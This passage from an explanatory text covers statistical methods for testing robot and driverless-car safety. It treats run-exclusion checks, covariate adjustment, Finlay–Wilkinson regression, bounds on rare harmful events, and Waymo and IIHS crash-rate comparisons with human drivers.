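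Lorite-Mora compared 174 laboratory recordings made before the software began writing the records with 87 made afterwards. The share with a complete record rose from 6.3% to 86.2%. Much of the increase was inevitable, because "complete" means meeting requirements that did not exist when the team made the earlier recordings. Laboratory practice had also improved in the meantime.

The checks rejected ten runs in which the software had exited normally but a drone-tracking program had published little or no data. In one set of 15 drone flights, counting every flight would have raised the average position error by 7%, from 71 to 76 mm. Two of the 15 used undeclared controller settings, and two ended early in mid-air. Another experiment, with only three usable flights, showed no clear difference.

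The software can detect a wrong condition only if it has a working check for it. Lorite-Mora deliberately introduced faults into simulated flights, and in all ten attempts the software counted flights in the wrong simulated world as valid because nobody had written a check for that fault. Another check looked only for one running process of each kind, so it passed a leftover simulation every time. Including these faulty flights raised the measured tracking error for hovering by 28%. Two new checks later stopped all 15 further attempts with faults that had previously gone undetected, though Lorite-Mora wrote the checks knowing what the faults were.

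Excluding runs can also hide danger. The checks after a run depend partly on its outcome, and one check rejected a flight because a drone's motor did not start. Excluding that flight is reasonable when comparing two policies, but not when estimating how often the whole robot will fail in service. If an operator stops a flight because the drone is heading for a wall, excluding it removes a near-collision from the results. A safety tester should exclude runs only for reasons unrelated to the policy's behaviour, and should report the failure rate with and without the excluded runs. RoboFACTS makes this possible by keeping excluded runs on file with the reason for each exclusion.

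The lighting test had the same problem as Cowling's. It checked whether the average brightness of the camera image fell within a range set for the declared light level. In simulation, a drone hovered twice at each of four levels, and all eight runs passed. On the real robot, automatic exposure made "lights on" and "lights off" look almost the same. With a fixed exposure, the two levels were clearly different, and the gate blocked a run in which the lighting was deliberately mismatched with the declared level. But the camera stream stalled on the first attempt that could have counted, and the session ended there, so every light level is still on the simulation-only list.

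### What happens when people keep the records by hand

*Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, 2022) covers ten months of tests at Kelo, a small company whose robot disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps. The lamps have to switch off when people are near, so detecting people is a safety function. The company had a reporting tool for linking each run to its recording, its software version and any failures. But only 116 of the 1,656 recordings, or 7%, appeared by name in a test report, because filling in the reports by hand took too much time for a small team.

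Some of the other recordings could still be identified from their file names and dates, so the company had lost less than 93% of its evidence. But to find out under which conditions the robot had missed a person, someone would have had to reconstruct the conditions for many of the recordings. The written tests of person detection also left some conditions unstated. They all used natural light, the same room and a single person, so they gave no evidence about groups of people or rooms at night.

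Ortega and colleagues recommend automating the records, and Ortega later worked on this for simulated tests. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) describes keeping separate records for the test campaign, the configuration and the individual run, because a team may use one configuration on different dates with different software. Automation is easier in simulation because the computer sets the weather, which someone has to measure in a street test.

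### Comparing like with like

The simplest adjustment is stratification, in which the tester divides the runs into groups with similar conditions and compares the systems within each group. The tester then averages the differences across groups, weighting each group, for example, by the target population's exposure to its conditions.

Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested a self-driving forklift against a driver with more than 20 years of experience. Both moved pallets on one outdoor test site in sun, cloud and rain of up to 2 mm an hour. The driver needed 83% of the machine's time. In 303 minutes of autonomous operation, people had to step in 25 times:

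| Weather | Share of the data | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 24% | 5.9 |
| Cloudy | 44% | 5.8 |
| Rainy | 32% | 2.5 |

At these rates, the same software would need about 3.8 interventions an hour in a test with rain 60% of the time, and 5.5 in a test with rain 10% of the time. Stratification would remove the difference, because the rates within each kind of weather are the same.

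The comparison with the driver could have the same problem, because Huemer and colleagues report the weather mix only for all their data combined. If a job took 12 minutes in rain and 15 in sun whoever was driving, and the driver worked in rain 80% of the time and the machine 20%, their averages would be 12.6 and 14.4 minutes. The driver would appear to need only 88% of the machine's time, although the two were equally fast in the same weather. There is no evidence that the weather was this unequal, but the published figures can't rule it out.

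The weather effect is also uncertain. If the shares in the table apply to the autonomous driving, about 97 minutes of it took place in rain, and the rainy rate comes from about four interventions. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 0.7 to 6.3 an hour, which includes the rate in sunshine. About two thirds of all interventions began with the collision-avoidance system, which stops the forklift until a person confirms that the way is clear. These interventions are therefore poor evidence of how often the forklift would hurt someone.

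### Adjusting with a line

Stratification requires enough runs of each system in every group, which becomes impractical with several conditions. Analysis of covariance uses a straight line instead. It assumes that the covariate affects every system equally, and corrects the difference between their averages:

$$\text{adjusted difference}=(\bar y_1-\bar y_2)-\gamma(\bar x_1-\bar x_2).$$

Here $\bar y$ is a system's average result, $\bar x$ is the average value of the covariate during its runs, and $\gamma$ is the slope. Suppose version 1 of a robot failed on 9% of runs in average rain of 3 mm an hour, and version 2 failed on 6% in average rain of 1 mm an hour. If each extra millimetre an hour adds 1.5 percentage points to either version's failure rate, the adjusted difference is $3-1.5\times2=0$, so the difference in rain accounts for all of version 2's lower failure rate.

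Adjustment is also useful when the tester assigns the systems at random. *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (2026), which compared methods on data from 50 medical trials, describes it as a recognised way to gain precision without making the comparison less valid. In the simplest case, adjusting for a covariate whose correlation with the result is $R$ multiplies the variance by $1-R^2$. With $R=0.5$, this improves precision as much as a third more runs would. The team should choose the covariates before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the set that favours its new version.

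The assumption of a common slope is often wrong for robots, for example when darkness affects cameras but not lidar. The tester can then give each system its own slope:

$$y_{ij}=\alpha_i+\gamma_i x_j+u_j+e_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the result of system $i$ in environment $j$, where an environment is one site in one season. The environment's covariate is $x_j$, and each system has its own line with intercept $\alpha_i$ and slope $\gamma_i$. The term $u_j$ covers anything else about the environment that shifts all systems' results equally, such as roadworks, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder for that system in that environment.

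The term $u_j$ cancels in the difference between two systems, leaving an expected difference of $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)x$. This depends on $x$, so no single number can describe which system is better or by how much. The tester has to give the difference at stated conditions, for example in dry weather and at 5 mm of rain an hour.

### Finlay–Wilkinson regression

Sites can be hard for reasons that nobody has measured. In that case the tester can use the average result of all systems at each site as the covariate. Breeders call this Finlay–Wilkinson regression after a paper from 1963, although Yates and Cochran had proposed it in 1938. Suppose two delivery robots have these success rates:

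| Site | System A | System B | Site average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 96% | 84% | 90% |
| Shopping street | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Station | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| Street market | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Average | 76% | 74% | 75% |

A system's slope shows how much its success rate changes when the site average changes by one point. To calculate it, the tester multiplies each success rate by the amount by which that site's average differs from 75, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the squared differences, which is 500. For A this gives

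$$\frac{15\times96+5\times85-5\times68-15\times55}{500}=1.4,$$

and for B it gives 0.6. When a site is 10 points harder on average, A loses 14 points and B loses 6. The lines cross at a site average of 72.5%. A is better at easier sites and B at harder ones, even though A has the higher overall average. An operator with many crowded sites should probably choose B.

*Significance and Stability Analysis of Genotype-Environment Interaction using GxEStat* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also looks at how far each result lies from its line. In the example, no result is more than 2 points away, so the lines describe both systems well. A system with a gentle slope but large deviations would still be unpredictable.

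Slopes from few environments are imprecise. Qin and colleagues analysed ten watermelon varieties at five locations over two years. The variety Fiesta F1 had a slope of 1.64, well above the average of 1, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they classed it as stable. A robot team should not treat a non-significant difference as evidence of stability, because a slope of 1.64 with a wide interval may mean that the system gets much worse at hard sites and that the trial was too small to show it.

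The site average also depends on which systems took part. With only two, the slopes always add up to 2, so B looks steady partly because A does not. If most of the systems use cameras, a "hard" site is mainly one that is hard for cameras. The average at a new site is also unknown until the systems have run there, so the method can't predict results for a site where the operator has only measured the conditions.

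### Predicting results in unseen environments

Hrachov and colleagues examined whether recorded conditions can predict results in new environments, using the Bangladeshi rice trials. For summer rice they had 40 covariates describing monthly weather and soil. They fitted several models to part of the data and compared the predictions with the yields in the rest.

In the easier test, they left out one location in one year and gave the models the actual weather there. This is a common way to test such models, but it is unrealistic, because nobody knows next year's weather when choosing a variety. In the harder test, they left out the whole year and the whole location, and the models received only the location's average weather in other years. The table shows the mean squared error in predicting the yield difference between two varieties, so lower is better:

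| Model | Actual weather known | Only average weather known |
|---|---|---|
| All varieties respond to the weather alike | 0.753 | 0.807 |
| Separate slopes for every covariate | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| Extended Finlay–Wilkinson, two combined covariates | 0.708 | 0.800 |

Extended Finlay–Wilkinson regression did best. It combines the 40 covariates into one or two weighted sums, using the weights that best account for differences in how varieties respond, and gives each variety a slope for each sum. Unlike the original method, it can make predictions for a place where nobody has run a trial.

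The improvement was about 6% when the models had the actual weather, but less than 1% when they did not. Even that figure may be too high, because Hrachov and colleagues calculated the weights from all the data, including the environments they later left out. They suggest that public weather and soil data may have been too coarse to capture conditions in the fields. A robotics team can measure conditions at the robot, which might improve its predictions.

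Hrachov and colleagues also estimated how wrong a prediction is likely to be. For one covariate, the variance of the prediction is

$$v_i=\operatorname{var}(\hat\alpha_i+\hat\gamma_i\hat\xi)+\gamma_i^2\sigma_x^2+v_R.$$

The hats mark estimates, and $\hat\xi$ is the covariate value that the tester expects. The first term is the uncertainty in the fitted line and in that expected value. The second term accounts for the actual weather differing from the expected value, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The last term, $v_R$, is the variation between places and years that the covariates do not explain.

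Squaring an estimated slope makes the second term too large on average, so Hrachov and colleagues subtract the slope's variance from the square. For example, if a robot's failure rate rises by 1.5 points per millimetre of rain, with a standard error of 0.5, and $\sigma_x^2$ is 4, the second term is $(1.5^2-0.5^2)\times4=8$ rather than 9.

The estimates were still too low. For differences between varieties in the harder test, the best model's average estimated variance was 0.626, but the actual mean squared error was 0.800, so intervals based on the estimate would be about 12% too narrow. Hrachov and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the variances are known exactly and the model is correct. A safety tester can likewise leave out whole sites and years, and widen the intervals if the actual errors are larger than the formula predicts.

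### Where adjustment goes wrong

Adjustment can correct only for measured conditions. In the forklift trial, many of the interventions in sunny weather happened because dust triggered the collision-avoidance system or the forklift had difficulty detecting pallets in direct sunlight. Rain may have helped partly by keeping the dust down, in which case a model based on rain alone would give poor predictions for a clean, paved yard. Unlike regression on the wrong covariate, randomization protects a comparison against unmeasured conditions.

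Inaccurate measurements also weaken the adjustment. If half the variation in the rain readings is random error because the weather station is a few miles away, the estimated slope will be about half its true size, and the adjustment will remove only about half of the bias.

Too many covariates can make a model fit past data well and predict badly. In the rice trials, the model with separate slopes for every covariate had 908 parameters and fitted the data far more closely than any other, but it predicted worse than the model in which all varieties respond alike. With two sites and one covariate, a fitted line passes through both points exactly, whatever the covariate is. If the second site is wetter, steeper and more crowded than the first, no analysis can show which of these differences caused the extra failures, even with more runs at the same two sites.

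A fitted line also becomes unreliable beyond the recorded conditions. A line through the forklift's rates, from 5.8 interventions an hour in dry weather to 2.5 at 2 mm of rain, would reach zero at 3.5 mm. Huemer and colleagues say the cameras work well in rain as long as the lens is protected from direct drops, but a storm might make that impossible. A tester should publish the range of each covariate and give no estimate outside it. Combinations of conditions need the same care, since a team may have tested in darkness and in rain but never in both at once.

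Adjusting for something that the robot itself changed can hide a real danger. Suppose two versions of a robot's policy each pass too close to people on 2% of runs when driving slowly and 8% when driving fast. Version A drives slowly on 90% of runs and version B on 30%, so their overall rates are 2.6% and 6.2%. If the tester stratifies by speed, the difference disappears. But version B is more dangerous because its policy drives fast more often. Adjusting for speed would be right only if something outside the policy had set it, such as a different speed limit at each site.

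The robot's influence on the measured conditions can be harder to notice. In Cowling's low-light runs, success was more common when the front camera's images were brighter on average, with a correlation of 0.40. But the average also depended on where the arm was, how the ball moved and how long the run lasted, so success could just as easily have affected the brightness. Cowling suggests using the brightness of the first image, which the camera takes before the arm has moved. For conditions that change during a run, the tester needs an instrument that the robot does not affect. A weather station can measure rain, and a fixed camera can count the people on a stretch of pavement before the robot comes into view.

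## Bounding rare harmful events

Comparing or adjusting rates requires counting events, but most test campaigns record few harmful events or none. Suppose a delivery robot has made 300 runs without hitting anyone or anything. Its observed rate of harm is zero, but the team needs to know how high the true rate could be.

### What a clean record rules out

Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful event on one run. If the runs are independent and all have the same $p$, the chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

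$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The exact bound for 300 clean runs is 0.99%, or about 1%. If the robot caused harm on more than 1% of runs, 300 clean runs in a row would occur less than one time in twenty.

A bound of 1 in 100 is weak evidence of safety, since a robot that hurt someone that often would be intolerable on a pavement. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 clean runs, which would take more than four years at 20 runs a day. The policy would probably change many times in that period. Runs by an old version count towards the bound only if the new version is at least as safe, and the team can't assume that.

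The method also works after a few harmful events. The numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, so one event in 300 runs gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. When exposure is measured in miles or hours, the tester divides the same numbers by that total.

### Runs that share a day

At 20 runs a day, the 300 runs took only 15 days, and runs on the same day share the weather, the state of the ground and much of the crowd. Let $m$ be the number of runs a day and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two runs on the same day. The variance of the average result is then larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

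$$D=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With $m=20$ and $\rho=0.2$, $D$ is 4.8. The 300 runs are equivalent to about $300/4.8\approx62$ independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 4.7%. If $\rho$ were 1, each day would count as a single run, and the bound after 15 days without a harmful event would be 18%. Making one run on each of 300 independent days would bring the bound back to 1%.

The 4.7% is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no events. The exact bound depends on how the risk varies from day to day. If harm occurs only on occasional bad days, when about 23% of runs cause harm, the bound is 4.3%. If each day's risk follows a beta distribution, a common model for varying rates, the bound is 2.6%.

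The team cannot estimate $\rho$ from a record with no harmful events either. It has to use more frequent events, such as emergency stops, and assume that harmful events cluster to the same degree.

### A condition with no runs

Suppose rain makes up 5% of the robot's exposure in service, but the team made all 300 runs in dry weather. The trial then rules out nothing about rain. Treating the dry runs as independent, the worst-case sum used earlier for unlisted conditions gives an overall rate of

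$$0.95\times1\%+0.05\times100\%\approx6\%.$$

Rain adds 5 percentage points to the upper bound, and more dry runs cannot reduce that amount. Nobody expects every rainy run to cause harm, as this worst case assumes, but any lower figure has to come from knowledge outside the trial.

A few runs in the missing condition can tighten the overall bound considerably. Sixty independent runs in rain with no harmful events would limit the rate there to about 5%, so rain would add only 0.25 percentage points to the overall bound. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the two together hold with at least 90% confidence.) The operator can also keep the robot out of the untested condition. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, suspended its Atlanta service when its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

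### Near misses as evidence

Counting clean runs is too slow for most teams. They can get more information from each run, but only by making further assumptions.

A surrogate measure is a frequent, recordable quantity that stands in for rare harm, such as the robot's closest distance to a person on each run. An extreme value model fits a curve to the closest approaches and extends it to a distance of zero, which means contact. Let $\zeta$ be the share of runs on which the robot comes closer than some threshold $u$. A standard model for those runs gives

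$$\Pr(\text{contact})=\zeta\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far below the threshold the robot typically comes and $\xi$ sets how quickly the closest approaches die out. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $\zeta e^{-u/\sigma}$.

Suppose the robot makes 2,000 runs without contact. On 100 of them it comes within 50 cm of someone, and on those runs its closest distance averages 40 cm. The estimated risk depends heavily on $\xi$:

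| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated risk of contact |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 in 156,000 runs |
| 0 | 1 in 3,000 runs |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1,150 runs |

With only 100 close approaches, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the data are compatible with all three rows. Counting clean runs alone would give only an upper bound of 1 in 667. The model gives an estimate, but a very uncertain one.

The model also assumes that contacts are more extreme versions of near misses. This assumption can fail when a robot occasionally doesn't detect a pedestrian at all. Unlike a robot that sees pedestrians but cuts corners too closely, it may have no near misses before it hits someone. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, similarly warn that the causes of minor car crashes are not necessarily common in severe ones, so researchers should be careful about predicting one from the other.

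### Testing more often where danger is likely

A team can also choose to test in hazardous conditions more often than they occur in service, and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If $y_i$ is 1 when run $i$ causes harm and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate in service is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is how often the conditions of that run occur in service and $g(x_i)$ is how often they occur in the test. If rain makes up 10% of service and 50% of the test, each rainy run gets a weight of 0.2 and each dry run a weight of 1.8.

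Testing where a hazard is common can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a robot meets a cyclist on a narrow path on 1% of its ordinary runs. The team would need 3,000 encounters without harm to bound the risk at 1 in 1,000 per encounter, which would take 300,000 ordinary runs. On a route where half the runs include such an encounter, it would take 6,000. Because only 1% of runs in service include the encounter, the hazard then adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk per run.

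Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, used a simulated version of this method. They modelled human drivers from 1.3 million miles of recorded driving, made the simulated drivers interact more intensely with an automated car, and corrected the results statistically. This shortened the test by a factor of 300 to 100,000. In a companion study, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), the distance needed to estimate a crash rate fell from 47 million miles to about 4,000. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) attributes much of the reduction to leaving out long stretches in which nothing happens.

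A field team will save less, because it can't make strangers drive more aggressively and can only choose riskier times and places. It also has to know how common the hazard is in service. If the robot actually meets cyclists on 2% of runs, the estimated contribution of this hazard is half what it should be. The estimate's precision also depends on how well the team judges which conditions are dangerous. In the rain example, one harmful event on a dry run counts as much as nine on rainy runs, so if most of the harm happens in dry weather, the estimate will be less precise than one from ordinary testing.

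### Staged hazards

Some hazards, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, are too rare and dangerous to wait for in ordinary testing. A team can stage this one with a soft dummy on a moving platform. If the robot avoids the dummy in all 300 trials, the upper bound on its collision risk is 1% per crossing. If a real child runs out once in 2,000 runs, this hazard adds at most 1 in 200,000 to the risk per run. Ordinary testing would need 600,000 runs without a collision to give the same bound.

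The calculation assumes the robot reacts to the dummy as it would to a child. A dummy may be easier to detect because it is always the same shape and moves at a steady speed, or harder because it doesn't swing its legs. The team can check part of this by comparing the distances at which the robot first detects dummies and real pedestrians. If it typically sees the dummy at 14 m and children at 9 m, the staged test is too easy.

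Because staged tests can all be run in one afternoon, shared conditions are again a problem. If the team stages all 300 crossings on one sunny track, they provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials would, and none about crossings in the dark. Staged tests also cover only hazards that somebody thought of. Simulation can produce many more variations, but the robot's sensors and surroundings are then also artificial.

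### Human drivers as a benchmark

Driverless taxis now cover enough miles to measure injury rates directly. Judging whether those rates are low requires a comparison with human drivers. Nobody randomly assigns trips to human drivers and driverless cars on the same streets at the same time, so researchers build a benchmark from human crash records, matched as closely as possible to where and how the driverless cars operate.

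Waymo publishes the largest comparison of this kind. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, requires from driverless car companies, and divides that count by the miles its cars have driven with no human driver. It calculates the human crash rate from crashes reported to police and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

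Waymo then corrects the human injury rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police, so Waymo multiplies the rate by $1/0.68$, or about 1.47. It doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

A further adjustment accounts for location, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. Waymo adopted it in October 2024, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The method divides the city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's share of miles there. Suppose humans have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. Driverless taxis that do three quarters of their driving in the centre should be compared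 with a benchmark of 5. A fleet with 3.5 crashes per million miles would appear to crash 17% more often than humans without the adjustment and 30% less often with it.

The correction can be large. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a fleet that began testing in parts of San Francisco where human crash rates were lower than in the county as a whole. After the fleet became a commercial taxi service and moved into denser areas, its benchmark was over 30% higher than the county average.

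### The RAVE checklist

The *RAVE Checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), quoted above on minor and severe crashes, makes fifteen recommendations for such comparisons. It came out of a January 2024 meeting of researchers, insurers and companies. Its authors include employees of Waymo and its former rival Cruise, as well as independent safety researchers.

The most important recommendation is to match both the crashes and the exposure. A common error is to compare crashes per mile for human drivers with crashed vehicles per mile for a driverless fleet. When two human drivers collide, national statistics may record one crash but include both drivers' miles. According to Waymo, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would therefore have a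 lower rate than human drivers, but would appear to have a higher one if compared with the 1.9 figure.

When researchers are unsure which method is right, the RAVE checklist recommends trying several or choosing the one that makes the driverless cars look less safe. It also asks them to describe the fleet and its operating conditions, state their uncertainty and report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Following the checklist makes unfair comparisons easier to spot, though it does not rule them out. The checklist has also prompted work on an international standard, according to Scanlon and colleagues.

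### Waymo's latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company draws its confidence intervals as error bars. The approximate intervals below come from its crash counts, treating the human benchmark as exactly known:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
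| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. The first row compares about 3 serious crashes with the 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

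These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the benchmark. The correction for unreported injuries is one possible source of error. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Three areas had no serious-injury crashes at all, so the zero-event bound applies to them:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound for Waymo, per million miles |
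|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of a rate below that of human drivers, and the Austin record is weaker evidence. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no crashes in this category about one time in seven, so a "100% reduction" there is little evidence of a lower rate. The counts could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of the category until it obtains the police report.

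### Conditions the benchmark does not match

Waymo does not match weather directly. None of its main cities has much snow, so neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes it, and the results don't show how the cars would do in a snowy city. Rain could bias the comparison if Waymo suspends service in storms while people keep driving, but the bias is probably small in these cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, found that only 4.9% of human crashes happened on wet roads, so removing all of them would lower the human crash rate by at most 4.9%.

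The comparison also doesn't match time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, when driverless taxis do a larger share of their driving than people do. *Do Time of Day and Day of Week Matter* adjusts for both place and time and obtains a benchmark 1.41 to 1.71 times the rate for the general population. Against that benchmark, Waymo's rates are lower by 82% for any injury (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% for airbag deployments (80% to 93%) and 90% for serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%). Ignoring time of day therefore seems, if anything, to make Waymo look slightly worse.

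The benchmark includes old cars, which lack some modern safety features. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that compared its fleet with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than cars of all ages, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap.

The comparison also excludes freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for freeway driving, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to use them yet.

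### Benchmarks built by the company

Waymo chooses the method, supplies the mileage and has an interest in the result. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that this is a general problem with deployed AI systems, because the operator usually has the best data. They want the methods to be open and independent researchers to repeat the work, though they don't consider such studies invalid.

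Cruise compared its cars with human taxi drivers in San Francisco, using an estimate that the humans crashed once every 15,414 miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises choices in that estimate that made the human crash rate look higher.

Waymo publishes its data, and it publishes human benchmarks before using them. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out that a company with many possible comparisons could otherwise wait until one became favourable and report only that. Publishing the benchmark early makes this harder, though the company still decides which benchmark to publish.

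The best reply is an independent study that used a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Driverless car companies have had to report even trivial contacts, so they read 736 crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, answering yes or maybe for 22%. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 with police-reported human crashes, without correcting for unreported crashes or for location within each urban area.

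Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), very close to Waymo's own result.

The judgements were subjective, but only large errors would reverse the result. Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged too minor. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal reports and found them for 16% of the crashes they had rated "no", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 68% of those rated "yes".

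The overall figures agree, but the benchmarks for San Francisco differ widely. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, their years differ, and they make neither of Waymo's adjustments. Waymo still has fewer injury crashes than the lower benchmark, but the reduction falls from 90% to 76%. For all police-reportable crashes, the IIHS study finds a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco. We can therefore be more confident that Waymo has fewer crashes than about how many fewer it has in any one city.

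The IIHS study is not fully independent either, because it uses Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions written by the companies. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, and no other operator publishes enough mileage data for this analysis.

### Empty cars and average drivers

A driverless taxi often travels with nobody inside, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag deployments is as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain the whole result, though they probably explain some of the reduction in injuries.

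The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026) identifies choosing an appropriate human for comparison as one of the main difficulties in deciding how safe is safe enough. In other research, Waymo has compared its cars with a model of an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

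### New cities

A low crash rate in five areas does not guarantee a low rate in the sixth. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is lower than the human rate by 71% in Phoenix, 90% in San Francisco, 65% in Los Angeles, 84% in Austin and 87% in Atlanta. For a new, similar city, the prediction-interval formula from the eight-site example gives a range from a reduction of about 97% to almost none. The formula is applied here to the logarithms of the ratios of Waymo's rates to the human rates. The range is wide partly because the multiplier is large (3.18) with only five areas, so it does not mean that a poor result is likely.

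Early results from a new city are also unreliable. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and the human rate would have produced 1.9. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 21 million miles and show a large reduction.

Before entering a city, the company relies on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular version of the system is safe enough to release. Crash data can test that argument only afterwards. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, warning that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The three researchers coded years of reports by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

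### Deaths

In 2016, the research institute RAND estimated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was below that of US drivers. RAND's figure comes from dividing the 3 in the zero-event bound by the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. No driverless fleet was close to that distance at the time, but Waymo has now almost reached it.

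Even so, Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately, and includes them with serious injuries. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but only 1.1 would be expected at the human rate in the same areas, so zero could easily have been luck. Over 271 million miles, that human rate would produce about six. A fleet with half the risk would have about three, but human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so even an improvement as large as halving fatal crashes could easily go undetected.

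The reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths more plausible but does not establish it, because a rare fault could cause a few fatal crashes without much effect on the number of injuries. Waymo also cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers, but this evidence assumes that the simulation is realistic.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Most driverless car companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which requires only crash reports. Jang collected 2,450 incidents involving automated driving systems from 2021 to 2026 and compared the 828 that occurred by the end of 2024, especially the driverless ones, with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. A language model sorted the written descriptions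 into crash types.

Since the companies report many trivial incidents, Jang repeated the comparison with several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only differences that appeared under all of them. Two did:

| Crash type | Share among driverless crashes, relative to its share among human crashes |
|---|---|
| One vehicle turns across another's path | 0.23 to 0.46 |
| Single vehicle, such as hitting a pole | 0.19 to 0.56 |

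A smaller share does not necessarily mean a lower rate. Suppose humans have 10 crashes per million miles, of which 2 involve a single vehicle, and a driverless fleet has 20, of which 2 do. The fleet's single-vehicle share is half as large because it crashes twice as often overall, but its rate of single-vehicle crashes is the same. Waymo's rate is in fact lower, since its single-vehicle injury crashes per mile are down by 97%. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies' rates are lower too.

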